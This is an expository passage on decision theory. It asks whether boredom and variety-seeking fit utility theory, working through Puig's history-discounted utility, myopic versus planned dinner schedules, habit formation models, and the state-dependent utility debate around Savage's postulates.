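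Some writers have argued that rational preferences must be separable across time. The textbook gives a case that is awkward for this view: a person who likes an occasional glass of wine, but not every day. Whether this person wants wine on Thursday depends on whether they will have it on Wednesday and Friday, which seems sensible. This person also violates stationarity, a related condition under which adding the same first day to two sequences never changes which is better. They prefer wine today to no wine, but might not if a week of daily wine came first.

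The usual argument for stationarity is that it protects people from disagreeing with their future selves, like someone who wants to eat well tomorrow but chooses a burger when tomorrow comes. The bored diner has no such disagreement, because on Monday morning she already wants pasta for Tuesday if she has curry on Monday, and on Tuesday, after the curry, she still wants it.

A defender of separability can answer that the lists are incomplete. The textbook suggests recording, for each day, whether the person has wine and whether they had it the day before, and leaves as an exercise whether their preferences are then separable. For our diner, we could replace "curry" with "fresh curry" and "repeated curry", and her utility would again be a sum of fixed values (10, 5, 8 and 4). But the entries could no longer vary independently. If Tuesday's entry is "repeated curry", Monday's must be some kind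 of curry, so we can't test for separability by changing Monday to pasta while holding Tuesday fixed. The new description makes her utility additive again, but it doesn't restore the independence between evenings that made adding the values appealing. It also raises the question of how far we may redescribe outcomes before the axioms rule nothing out.

### Too many histories

Even if utility over histories answers the objection, it isn't much use on its own. With three dishes and thirty evenings, there are about 206 trillion possible months of dinners, and nobody has a ready-made preference between most of them. People work out how good a month would be from how good its evenings would be, and economists need a rule for doing so.

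Their standard rule is discounted utility, which Paul Samuelson proposed in a five-page article in 1937. It gives a sequence of dinners x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the value

U = u(x₀) + δu(x₁) + δ²u(x₂) + …

Here u gives each dish a fixed value, and δ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that measures patience. If δ is 0.9, tomorrow's dinner counts nine tenths as much as the same dinner today. With three dishes on the menu, the rule needs only four numbers to value a month of dinners, one for each dish and one for patience.

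This simplicity requires assuming consumption independence. *Taste for Variety* (Puig 2022) points out that a person with discounted utility always chooses the same favourite from the same menu. If curry is worth 10 and pasta 8, the person eats curry thirty nights in a row. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because curry is still worth 10 and pasta 8 every evening.

Samuelson didn't believe people were like this. Frederick and colleagues quote him as saying that it is "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximizes such a sum. They also quote his later comment that the wine he drank yesterday and will drink tomorrow can be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today. Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the formula from axioms in 1960, also saw no clear reason why consumption in one period shouldn't affect the value of consumption in another. According to Frederick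 and colleagues, economists adopted the formula mainly because it was simple and looked like compound interest. They add that people don't usually regard their departures from the formula as mistakes, though they do regard many well-known violations of expected utility that way.

The impression that boredom refutes utility theory probably comes largely from this formula. Most economics students learn this version of utility for problems that involve time, and boredom does show that it is wrong as a description of how people eat.

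Discounted utility makes a second assumption, which Frederick and colleagues call utility independence. The formula adds up the discounted values of the periods, so it leaves no room for preferring a steady week to one with the same total that alternates between delight and misery. A person could reject this assumption without getting bored, and most models of boredom keep it. They let the value of each evening depend on the evenings before it, and then add up the values as usual.

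### Satiation and recovery

Puig's model, called history-discounted utility, gives each dish three numbers. The intrinsic value, u₀, is what the dish is worth when the person isn't tired of it at all. The satiation parameter, λ, is the fraction of its current value that the dish keeps each time the person eats it. The recovery parameter, β, controls how quickly the value comes back. On each evening when the person doesn't eat the dish, we divide its value by β, capping the result at u₀. Both λ and β are above 0 and at most 1.

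On evening t, the value of a dish x is its intrinsic value multiplied by a freshness factor ψ:

uₜ(x) = ψₜ(x) × u₀(x)

The factor starts at 1 and then follows a simple law of motion:

- ψₜ(x) = λψₜ₋₁(x) if the person ate x the evening before
- ψₜ(x) = the smaller of 1 and ψₜ₋₁(x)/β if they did not

In one of Puig's examples, a dish has an intrinsic value of 10, and λ and β are both 0.8. The person eats it on the first two evenings, nothing on the third, and something else on the fourth. The dish is worth 10, 8, 6.4, 8 and 10 on the first through fifth evenings.

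The person's total utility is the discounted sum of these values over the evenings, plus a separate value for the money they have each evening. If λ is 1 for every dish, the person never tires of any of them and the model reduces to discounted utility. With three dishes, the model needs ten numbers for the food and the discounting, compared with four for discounted utility and 206 trillion for an unrestricted utility function over a month.

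Puig proves that a person's preferences fit the model if and only if they satisfy ten axioms. Several are familiar, such as that the person can rank all sequences of dinners and money, that the ranking is transitive and continuous, and that they prefer more money to less. Whatever they have eaten so far, any dish must be better than nothing and worse than some amount of money. Their ranking of dishes on a given evening can't depend on how much money they have. Puig also includes the VNM independence axiom, applied to lotteries over the evening's dinner, so a bored person who fits the model still maximizes expected utility.

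The axioms about boredom use compensation, the amount of money that would make a person just willing to skip a dish. Suppose the diner would need $10 to skip curry on the first night but, after eating it, only $5 to skip it on the second. Under the satiation axiom, eating a dish always reduces its compensation by the same proportion. Under the recovery axiom, avoiding a dish never reduces its compensation, and raises it by a constant proportion until it is back to its original level.

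The last two axioms deal with time. Under the first, a person is indifferent between a sequence of dinners and the same sequence with every dinner replaced by its compensation. Money doesn't get boring in this model, so the resulting sequence of payments has no boredom in it. The final axiom requires the person to compare these payments by ordinary discounting. This neatly separates boredom from patience, which is otherwise difficult because someone who passes up curry tonight might be tired of it or might be saving it for later.

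We can also measure the parameters from the compensations, without asking anyone how bored they feel. If a dollar is always worth the same to the diner, her satiation parameter for curry is 5/10, or 0.5. If she would want $8 to skip curry after one evening of something else, her recovery parameter is 5/8, or 0.625. Puig mentions a rival explanation from psychology, that people switch products because they need stimulation rather than because they are sated. The same equations would fit that explanation, and only the meaning of the parameters would change.

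The requirement that every dish stays better than nothing is the least realistic axiom, because people can tire of a food until they would rather have none. Puig drops it in an extension that measures value against a mild poison instead of against nothing. Going without then has a positive value, so a dish can become worse than nothing. In Puig's example, a dish starts at 10 and loses half its value with each helping, so after two helpings it is worth 2.5, less than the 4 that going without is worth.

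### Five evenings, with and without planning

Two people can get bored at the same rate, yet one can make much worse use of the menu. Puig compares someone who plans the whole sequence with a myopic person, who each evening chooses what they would enjoy most that evening.

Planning sometimes makes no difference. Suppose fresh curry is again worth 10 and fresh pasta 8, with λ at 0.5, and that β is also 0.5, so one evening off restores a dish completely. Over five evenings, the myopic diner has curry, pasta, curry, pasta and curry, for an undiscounted total of 46, which is the most any plan can achieve.

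Now suppose boredom is stronger and takes longer to wear off. Eating a dish cuts its value to a quarter, and each evening off doubles it, so λ is 0.25 and β is 0.5. The value of a fresh curry falls from 10 to 2.5 once eaten and returns to 10 after two evenings off. The diner may also skip dinner, which is worth 0.

| Evening | Myopic diner | Value | Planner | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | curry | 10 | curry | 10 |
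| 2 | pasta | 8 | pasta | 8 |
| 3 | curry | 5 | nothing | 0 |
| 4 | pasta | 4 | curry | 10 |
| 5 | curry | 2.5 | pasta | 8 |
| Total | | 29.5 | | 36 |

On the third evening, curry is back up to 5 and pasta is at 2. The myopic diner eats the curry, which would have been worth 10 if she had waited another day. She makes the same mistake with the pasta on the fourth evening, and by the fifth neither dish is worth much. The planner goes hungry once and gets two more dinners at full value. Starting with pasta and swapping the two dishes throughout would also give 36, but a planner with any impatience would start with curry.

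If the diner has to eat something every evening, the best plan is pasta, curry, pasta, pasta, curry, with a total of 33. She starts with the dish she likes less and accepts a pasta dinner worth only 1 on the fourth evening so that she can have two curries at their full value. Someone who watched only the first evening would conclude that she preferred pasta.

Puig gives a longer example with three dishes, worth 5, 4 and 3, over nine evenings. The best plan is to eat all three in order of value, skip an evening, and eat all three again. On the eighth evening the planner doesn't skip, because too little time is left to benefit from skipping, and eats the second-best dish so that the best one can recover for the last evening.

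The utility function over histories ranks the planner's five evenings above the myopic diner's. The two have the same tastes, but the myopic diner doesn't maximize this function because she ignores how tonight's dinner will affect tomorrow's. Planning takes effort, though. Two dishes and the option of skipping already allow 243 schedules over five evenings, and Puig imagines someone choosing a restaurant every Saturday for the rest of their life. Looking only a few weeks ahead would be a reasonable shortcut for that person.

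The loss from short-sightedness can be much greater over a long period. Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer (2024), in *A Taste for Variety*, study a model in which an option's value depends on how often the person has chosen it in the past. An option with intrinsic value u that makes up a fraction φ of past choices is now worth (1 − γφ)u, where γ measures the taste for variety. In their example, two options have intrinsic values of 1 and 10, and γ is 0.9. A greedy person, who always takes whatever is best at the moment, chooses the better option every time, so its value falls towards 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1, which is what the worse option is worth to someone who has never chosen it.

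Under their formula for the best long-run mixture, a person chooses the poor option about 45% of the time and the good one about 55%. The average value is about 3.05, three times what the greedy person ends up with. The poor option adds very little value directly, but including it keeps the good option from losing its value through repetition.

Someone may also plan carefully but mispredict their own boredom. In *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, Baucells and Sarin (2007) calculate how a hungry shopper would divide a budget of 100 between two goods for the next ten days. Only one of the goods becomes less enjoyable with use. A shopper who correctly predicts this effect buys 25 units of that good. A shopper who expects to stay as hungry as they are now buys 50, and gets a total utility of 17.0 instead of 18.2. Unlike the myopic diner, this shopper looks ahead, but is wrong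 about how much they will enjoy the food.

### Other ways to let the past count

Baucells and Sarin's own model of satiation works differently from Puig's. It treats each helping as an addition to what is left over from earlier ones. Let y be the amount left over. Eating an amount x is worth v(y + x) − v(y), where v is a curve that rises more and more slowly. Before the next period, a fraction γ of the total remains, so the new y is γ(y + x). (This γ is a different quantity from the taste for variety in the previous model.)

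Suppose v is the square root and γ is 0.5. The first helping is worth √1 − √0 = 1. Half of that helping carries over to the next day, so a second helping is worth √1.5 − √0.5, or about 0.52, which is close to the rule that a repeated dish is worth half as much.

The satiation model handles short gaps between helpings better than discounted utility does. Two slices of cake now should be about as good as one now and another a few seconds later. With the same square-root curve, discounted utility gives √2, or about 1.41, for eating both at once, but 1 + 1 = 2 for eating them a few seconds apart, because it values each period separately. In the satiation model, almost all the satiation from the first slice remains after a few seconds, so the second adds only √2 − 1 and the total is about 1.41 either way. *Satiation in Discounted Utility* explains that the two models give the same results when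 the gaps are long enough for satiation to wear off completely.

Puig objects that models like Baucells and Sarin's tie satiation and recovery together for no good reason. In their model, a single number, γ, controls both how much one helping reduces the value of the next and how long the effect lasts. Puig's example is a person who tires of oysters quickly and recovers slowly, but tires of chocolate slowly and recovers quickly. This isn't the best example, since a high γ for oysters and a low one for chocolate would produce roughly that pattern. A harder case for their model is a dish that loses half its value overnight but regains it all after one evening off. With the square-root curve, a dish worth 0.52 on the second day in a row is worth only about 0.62 after a day off. Puig's model can easily represent a full recovery, but it leaves out portion sizes, which Baucells and Sarin's handles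 well.

Past consumption can also make people want more of something. In models of habit formation, people compare their consumption, x, with a reference level, r, which moves towards what they have consumed recently. Baucells and Sarin value consumption at v(x − r) and set the next period's r to αx + (1 − α)r, where α is the speed of adjustment. Someone who gets used to good hotels enjoys them less than at first, but would also miss them more.

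Baucells and Sarin combine satiation and habit in an example where a person chooses between two cuisines, such as Indian and American, on each of ten evenings. One cuisine, A, is better, but its value depends on past meals, while B always has the same value. If A causes only satiation, the best plan is to alternate, starting with A, and have A on the last two evenings. If A causes only a habit, the best plan is to have A on all ten evenings. With both effects, the person should alternate for the first six evenings and then have A on the remaining four, because by then the habit has become stronger than the satiation.

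Rozen's *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation* (2010) provides axioms for the main habit models, in which people judge their present consumption against their own past consumption. Rozen again relies on compensation, using it to wean a person off their habits so that different pasts can be compared. Puig describes most earlier variety-seeking models as the inverse of these habit models, and a theory of fixed preferences can handle boredom and addiction with much the same mathematics.

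Each of these formulas assigns one number to a whole history, so any of them can serve as a VNM utility function if the person also ranks lotteries over histories by the average of that number.

In *History-dependent Preferences*, Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer (2026) model a person who ranks pairs, each made up of an option and the history before it, rather than whole histories. For example, the person might compare coffee after a week of tea with tea after a week of coffee. A person who satisfies the taste-for-variety axiom never likes an option more for having just chosen it again. Under the opposite axiom, familiarity, they never like it less. The framework also allows a person to like a new song more over the first few plays and then tire of it.

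Under two of their other axioms, neither repeating a whole history nor rearranging it affects preferences, so only the frequency of each past choice matters. This excludes the diner with two evenings out, who would value curry on a third evening more after curry and then pasta than after pasta and then curry, even though she has eaten each dish once in both cases. Assuming that only the last few choices matter doesn't fix this, because Dolgopolov and colleagues show that, combined with these axioms, it makes history irrelevant. We could repeat any history that includes both dishes enough times, then rearrange it so that the most recent dinners were all curry or all pasta, and the two versions would be equivalent under the axioms. Their model therefore suits someone who has eaten too much curry over a lifetime, but Puig's is more suitable for someone who is bored of curry because they had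 it last night.

### Novelty as information and novelty as taste

Someone might choose a new dish because they are tired of the old ones, or because they want to find out whether they like it. The second reason doesn't require a change in taste, or even a utility function over histories.

Suppose the diner never gets bored and knows that curry is worth 10 to her. The restaurant adds a salad she has never tried. It is equally likely to be worth 12 or 4 to her, and she will know which after one taste. If she has only one evening, she should choose curry, since the salad is worth 8 on average. But if she has five evenings, she should try the salad first. If it is worth 12, she has it every evening, for a total of 60. Otherwise she gets 4 on the first evening and goes back to curry for the other four, for a total of 44. The average is 52, compared with 50 for five evenings of curry.

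Economists call this benefit the value of information. On average, trying the salad leaves her 2 worse off on the first evening and 1 better off on each later evening, so it is worth doing only if she has more than two evenings left afterwards. The benefit disappears once she knows what the salad is like, whether she has tried it herself or a friend with exactly the same tastes has told her.

If the salad turns out to be worth 4, she will have chosen salad over curry on Monday and curry over salad on Tuesday, as the bored diner does. She switches only because her beliefs have changed. Her utility function is time-separable and gives each dish the same value throughout.

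A taste for newness works differently. Suppose the diner knows the salad is worth 8 but gets an extra 3 from eating anything for the first time. She will have the salad once, at 11, and then go back to curry at 10. She would try the salad even on her last evening, when she could not use the information, and even if her friend had described it perfectly. To represent her preferences, we have to include in the outcome whether she has eaten the dish before, so her utility depends on history, as the bored diner's does.

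Puig describes two stages of switching in the earliest experiments on brand loyalty, by Tucker in 1964 and McConnell in 1968. Participants chose repeatedly among unfamiliar products, at first exploring all of them and later alternating among a few favourites. Puig attributes the first stage to learning and the second to a desire for variety, since by then the participants knew what they liked. History-discounted utility models only the second stage, and it assumes that the person is already familiar with every product.

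Someone with a taste for newness would also try every product once, so the first stage doesn't by itself show that the participants wanted information. The second stage is harder to explain by either kind of novelty, because the favourites were no longer new and the participants had little left to learn about them. Dolgopolov and colleagues likewise hold that uncertainty and the search for information can't fully explain variety-seeking.

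Puig's equations don't capture a taste for newness very well either. Setting β to 1 would prevent a dish from ever recovering its value, which is right for newness, since a dish can only be new once. But every further helping would also reduce its value. For the diner who likes new things, the value of a salad falls by 3 after her first one and then stays at 8.

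## The view that changing tastes belong in Savage's states

A diner who likes pasta on mild days, salad on hot days and curry on cold days changes her order with the weather, whatever she ate the night before. We could put the weather into the outcome, just as we put Monday's dinner into the history, or we could leave the outcomes as plain dishes and let the value of each dish depend on the weather. Leonard Savage's theory of decision has a place for the weather, because it separates the state of the world from what the person gets, but its postulates rule out tastes that change with the state. Even if we relax those postulates, boredom fits badly into the states.

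### States, consequences and acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), Savage illustrates his terms with a cook making an omelette. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. In one state the sixth egg is good, and in the other it is rotten. An event is a set of states.

A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives the cook a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first leads to a six-egg omelette if it is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. Throwing it away leads to a five-egg omelette in both states, and wastes an egg if it was good. Each of these options is an act, which Savage treats as a function that assigns a consequence to every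 state, so two options with the same consequences in every state are the same act.

Savage says we might call consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". Hunger and boredom are states of the person, so in his terms they already belong with the consequences.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given. Savage starts only from a person's preferences among acts and derives both probabilities and utilities from them.

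### The postulates

Savage makes seven assumptions about these preferences, labelled P1 to P7. P1 requires the person's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. Savage reports that when he notices a circle in his own preferences, he feels much as he does when he finds a contradiction in his beliefs, and he has no trouble reversing one of the preferences.

P2 is a formal version of what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

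To state this without referring to knowledge, Savage defines preference given an event. To find out whether a diner prefers curry to pasta given rain, we offer her two acts that differ only if it rains, such as "curry if it rains, $5 if not" and "pasta if it rains, $5 if not". If she prefers the first act, she prefers curry given rain. P2 requires her preference to stay the same if we replace the $5 in both acts with $50 or a parking fine.

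P2 is Savage's counterpart to the VNM independence axiom, and the common choices in Allais's problem violate both. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) recounts that Savage gave inconsistent answers when he met Allais in Paris, and revised them once someone pointed this out.

Savage also shows that a person's preference given an event matches what they would plan to choose after learning that the event had occurred. This makes his theory attractive for describing people whose choices vary. A diner who orders curry on cold days and salad on hot ones may have a single, unchanging ranking of acts, in which curry is better given cold weather and salad is better given hot weather.

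Savage ranks two consequences by comparing two constant acts, each of which gives one of the consequences in every state. P3 requires the person to rank the two consequences the same way given any event, unless they treat the event as virtually impossible. This sounds harmless if the consequences are sums of money, since most people prefer $20 to $10 whether or not it rains.

P4 concerns bets. In Savage's example, someone has a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer them a dollar if they pick a good one. If they pick the brown egg, they consider it at least as likely to be good as the white one. P4 requires them to make the same choice for any other prize they would like to win, such as a penny. Savage also promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that the person's need for a good egg doesn't affect the bet.

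Someone can violate P3 without violating P4, or P4 without violating P3, though the two are easy to confuse. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, shows this with the case of Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. The economist Robert Aumann sketched the case in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987.

Suppose the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If Mr. Smith's wife lives, x dollars will have a utility of x to him. If she dies, he will become more cautious about money, and the utility will be √x. He prefers more money in either case, so he satisfies P3. He can bet either on the operation failing or on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives.

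| Prize | Bet on the one-in-ten event | Bet on failure |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × √100 = 5 |
| $9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 |

He bets on the one-in-ten event when the prize is $100 but on failure when it is $9, which violates P4. Baccelli points out that this isn't irrational, because rationality doesn't require a person to be equally cautious whatever happens.

In another of Baccelli's versions, the operation has a two-in-three chance of success, and Mr. Smith would give up all worldly concerns if his wife died. The utility of x dollars would then be −x. He prefers more money to less overall, but prefers less money to more given her death, so he violates P3. Baccelli proves that he still satisfies P4.

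The other three postulates are more technical. P5 requires the person to prefer some consequence to another. P6 requires that, whenever the person prefers one act to another, we can divide the world into events so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on any one of them wouldn't affect the preference. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many consequences. It requires that if the person doesn't prefer an act to getting any of a second act's possible consequences for certain, they don't prefer the first act to the second.

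We can see how these assumptions produce numerical probabilities by imagining a coin that the diner considers fair. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of heads and tails. Suppose she would rather bet on rain than on 307 of these sequences, but would rather bet on 308 of them than on rain. Her probability of rain is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3, and more tosses would narrow this range. P6 lets Savage do the same without assuming that such a coin exists.

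Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery, and Savage derives utilities in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern did. If we leave aside the infinite number of states that P6 requires, the person ranks each act f by

EU(f) = p(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + … + p(sₙ)u(f(sₙ))

where f(s) is the consequence of f in state s. The person's preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and the utilities up to scale and zero point. The function u depends only on the consequence. The state affects which consequence the person gets and how likely it is, but not how much the consequence is worth.

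### The umbrella and the sunglasses

Suppose there is an even chance of rain or sun tomorrow, and someone can choose between two acts.

| Act | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | umbrella | sunglasses |
| Mismatched | sunglasses | umbrella |

Almost everyone would choose the matched act. But both acts give an even chance of an umbrella or sunglasses, so they yield the same lottery over objects. A VNM utility function over the two objects gives each act the value ½u(umbrella) + ½u(sunglasses), so it must rank them equally whatever utilities we assign. The lottery specifies how likely the person is to get each object, but not the weather when they get it. Adding fixed values for two evenings' dinners lost information in a similar way.

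Acts keep this information, and we can use it by letting utility depend on both the state and the object. Let u(s, x) be 10 if object x is useful in state s and 0 if it is useless. The matched act is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and the mismatched act is worth 0.

Savage's theory does not work this way, though many people assume it does. His formula contains u(f(s)), not u(s, f(s)), so it gives the two acts the same value, just as the VNM function does. The person who prefers the matched act violates P3. An umbrella in all weathers and sunglasses in all weathers are each worth 5 to them, so they are indifferent between these two constant acts. P3 then requires them to be indifferent given rain too, even though the umbrella is then worth 10 and the sunglasses nothing. If the chance of rain were 60%, they would prefer the constant umbrella by 6 to 4, and P3 would require them to prefer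 an umbrella even given sunshine.

### The picnic

Savage knew about such cases. In his example, someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned there would be no water nearby. If the consequences are owning a bathing suit and owning a racket, this reversal violates P3.

Savage replies that this misdescribes the problem. Buying the bathing suit and buying the racket are acts, and the consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while everyone else swims. If we carry this analysis far enough, he argues, learning where the picnic will be should never change how someone ranks the consequences.

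We can treat the umbrella in the same way. The consequences are now staying dry under an umbrella, getting wet with sunglasses in your pocket, being comfortable in the sun, and squinting while you carry an umbrella. If we assign them utilities of 10, 0, 10 and 0, respectively, the matched act is again worth 10 and the mismatched act 0, but utility no longer depends on the state.

But after this change, we can tell the two options apart without acts. The matched option gives an even chance of staying dry or being comfortable in the sun, and the mismatched option gives an even chance of getting wet or squinting. These are different lotteries, and an ordinary VNM function can rank them. Savage's remedy is therefore the same as the orthodox reply to the boredom objection, which puts whatever the person cares about into the outcome, so it offers no alternative to anyone who finds that reply unsatisfactory.

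The remedy also makes some acts hard to imagine. Savage allows any function from states to consequences as an act, and he needs constant acts to define the ranking of consequences. To rank staying dry under an umbrella in the rain, the person has to consider an act that gives them this experience in every state, including the sunny one. They would also have to consider a refreshing swim at a picnic with no water. Looser descriptions, perhaps "comfortable" and "uncomfortable", would make constant acts easier to imagine, but they could leave out something the person cares about, such as the weather, and that would make P3 harder to satisfy.

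### Small worlds

Savage's analysis has no obvious stopping point, because the value of a swim might depend on the water temperature or on who else comes. Taken to the limit, his theory would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says that we can't even plan a picnic that way. He contrasts "look before you leap" with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". In practice we follow the first proverb only within a small world, a simplified problem that ignores most of the differences between states.

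Binmore argues that many later economists forgot this restriction and treated Savage's theory as the rational way to make any decision. He says the restriction matters because Savage expected people to revise their first judgments until they were consistent, which they can do only if they can work through every contingency in advance.

Savage illustrates a small world with the choice facing Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats the cars and the money as consequences. But the convertible will be worth more to Jones if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money. In Savage's terms, a consequence in the small world, such as owning the convertible, is an act in the larger world, with uncertain consequences.

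Jones may therefore violate some of the postulates in the small world even if he satisfies all seven in the larger one. Savage shows that P1 and P2 carry over automatically but P3 doesn't. The choice between the umbrella and the sunglasses is a small world in which P3 fails. A menu is often another such world, because the label "curry" doesn't determine how much the diner will enjoy the dish.

A small world can also satisfy all the postulates and still be misleading. Suppose Jones thinks he has an even chance of getting his holiday. The convertible is worth 12 to him if he gets the holiday and 4 if he doesn't, or 8 on average. A ticket that gives him the convertible only if he gets the holiday is worth ½ × 12 = 6, which is three quarters of the car's average value. If we assumed that the car was always worth 8, we would wrongly conclude that he thought the chance of the holiday was 3/4. Savage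 doubted that anyone was likely to be misled in this way, but admitted that he couldn't find a practical test to rule it out. The same confusion of beliefs with tastes can arise wherever utility depends on the state.

### Giving up P3

Instead of redescribing the consequences, we can keep them as they are and change the theory. A person with state-dependent expected utility ranks acts by

p(s₁)u(s₁, f(s₁)) + p(s₂)u(s₂, f(s₂)) + … + p(sₙ)u(sₙ, f(sₙ))

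This view easily accounts for the diner whose orders depend on the weather. If each dish has a utility of 10 for her in the weather it suits and 4 in any other, a single fixed utility function explains all her orders.

She satisfies P2, because each state contributes a separate term to the sum. If two acts give the same thing in the sun, those terms are equal and can't affect the comparison. But she violates P3, and deleting P3 from Savage's list wouldn't allow her preferences, because the other six postulates imply it. The umbrella example also violates P7. Getting sunglasses for certain is worth 5, no more than getting either object for certain. P7 therefore requires it to be no better than the mismatched act, which always gives one of these objects, but that act is worth 0.

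State-dependent utility therefore needs axioms of its own. For a finite number of states, Debreu's theorem of 1960 provides them, with states taking the place of the evenings in a week of dinners. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, give a version for acts that pay money, where at least three of the states matter to the person. The person's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, more money is better in every state that matters, and the sure-thing principle holds, if and only if the person ranks acts by a sum

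V₁(f(s₁)) + V₂(f(s₂)) + … + Vₙ(f(sₙ))

in which each V is a continuous function that rises with the payment in any state that matters. Each V combines the probability of a state with the utility of money in that state.

Separability is more plausible here than it was for dinners, because only one of the states ever occurs.

The main theorem in Wakker and Zank's paper extends this result to infinitely many states, as in Savage's own theory. It assumes that each act's payments stay within some limits, and that we can split any event that matters to the person into two events that both matter. The person then has to satisfy four conditions:

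- The ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- Raising the payment on any event that matters makes an act better.
- The ranking is continuous, in the sense that a small enough change in an act's payments across all the states never reverses a strict preference.
- The sure-thing principle holds.

These conditions hold if and only if there is a continuous function V that ranks the acts and has two properties. If we divide the states into any finite number of events, V is the sum of a separate value for each event. If an act pays the same amount throughout an event, that event's value rises with the amount, or stays constant if the event doesn't matter.

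With a stronger continuity condition, Wakker and Zank can write V as an integral of u(s, f(s)), the counterpart of the sum above for infinitely many states. *On conditioning and consistency for nonlinear functionals* (2024) derives the same kind of integral, again assuming that at least three separate events matter.

Wakker and Zank present their theorem as a state-dependent extension of Savage, but it doesn't cover the umbrella case. They drop P4 but still assume that more money is better in every state. Their theorem therefore applies to Mr. Smith if he would become cautious, but not if he would renounce the world. It also applies to their example of health insurance, because illness can change how much money is worth to someone without making it unwelcome. They keep this restriction partly because dropping it allows odd preferences. In one of their examples, a person satisfies the sure-thing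 principle but would rather have nothing than an act that pays at least 1 in every state.

To cover the umbrella example, we need a theorem that allows the ranking of consequences to reverse from one state to another. Hill (2010), in *An additively separable representation in the Savage framework*, proves one that requires neither P3 nor P4. Hill assigns a weight to each combination of a state and a consequence. An act selects one consequence for each state, and its value is the total weight of the combinations it selects. The theorem needs infinitely many states, but two are enough to show the idea. We could give a weight of 5 to an umbrella in the rain, 5 to sunglasses in the sun, and 0 to the other two combinations. An act that gives us the umbrella in the rain and the sunglasses in the sun then has a value of 10, while an act that swaps them has a value of 0.

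In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler also propose axioms for preferences that depend on events, but the probabilities in their representation are not unique.

### Why boredom is not a state

We could try to treat the bored diner like the one who follows the weather, with "tired of curry on Tuesday" and "not tired of curry on Tuesday" as the states. Suppose again that curry is worth 10 to her when she isn't tired of it and 5 when she is, and that pasta is worth 8 when she isn't tired of it. She is considering two plans for Monday and Tuesday.

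| Plan | Not tired of curry on Tuesday | Tired of curry on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Curry, then curry | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Pasta, then curry | 8 + 10 = 18 | 8 + 5 = 13 |

The diner should start with pasta, even though curry on both evenings is better by 2 in each column and is therefore the right choice by the sure-thing principle. If she eats curry on Monday she will be tired of it on Tuesday, and if she eats pasta she won't, so her real choice is between 15 for curry on both evenings and 18 for starting with pasta. The businessman could reason from the sure-thing principle because buying a property doesn't affect who wins the election, but the diner's choice on Monday determines which column she ends up in.

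Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, quotes Joyce and Wakker, who both say that Savage's framework is unsuitable when people's choices can affect the states. Baccelli distinguishes control from influence. A manager who decides whether her own employee gets a promotion has control over that event. If she can only advise a colleague about another employee, and so move the chance of a promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4, she has influence over it. The diner has control over whether she is tired of curry.

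Baccelli argues that the framework can still be useful to an observer who sees how someone bets but not what else they do. In the simplest case, the person values a bet at the highest expected utility they could get from it with any of their hidden actions.

Suppose the diner cares far more about $100 than about what she eats on Monday. A bet that pays $100 if she is tired of curry on Tuesday is worth the full $100 to her, because she can eat curry on Monday and win. The opposite bet is also worth $100, because she can eat pasta on Monday instead. No probability explains both values, since each event would need a probability of 1. Baccelli's model accounts for both, but it assumes that the utility of the prizes doesn't depend on the state. It describes someone who uses her boredom to win money, and doesn't explain how boredom changes the value of curry.

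### Whole plans as acts

Savage has a better way to handle choices that affect later ones. If the cook breaks a rotten egg into the bowl, he has to decide again what to do about breakfast. Savage replaces the act of breaking the egg into the bowl with several longer acts, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if the omelette is ruined. The cook then chooses once, at the start, between plans that cover the later decisions too.

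We can do the same for the diner. Her acts are plans for both evenings, the consequences are histories, and the states contain only facts she can't affect. Suppose the restaurant has a one-in-four chance of running out of pasta on Tuesday, whatever she orders on Monday.

| Plan | Pasta available on Tuesday | No pasta on Tuesday | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, then pasta if possible, otherwise curry | 18 | 15 | 17.25 |
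| Pasta, then curry | 18 | 18 | 18 |

She should have pasta on Monday. This time she can safely compare the plans state by state. The second plan is as good as the first if there is pasta on Tuesday and better if there isn't, so it is better overall however small the chance of a shortage. The states represent her uncertainty about the kitchen, and her boredom appears only in the values of the histories, so this is again utility over histories.

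The states can still include a person's tendency to get bored. Savage's cook might not know whether one rotten egg is enough to spoil a six-egg omelette, so Savage divides each of the two original states according to the answer, which makes four. Similarly, the diner might not know whether she tends to tire of curry after one helping. She can't choose whether she has this tendency, so it can be part of the state, although being tired of curry on Tuesday can't.

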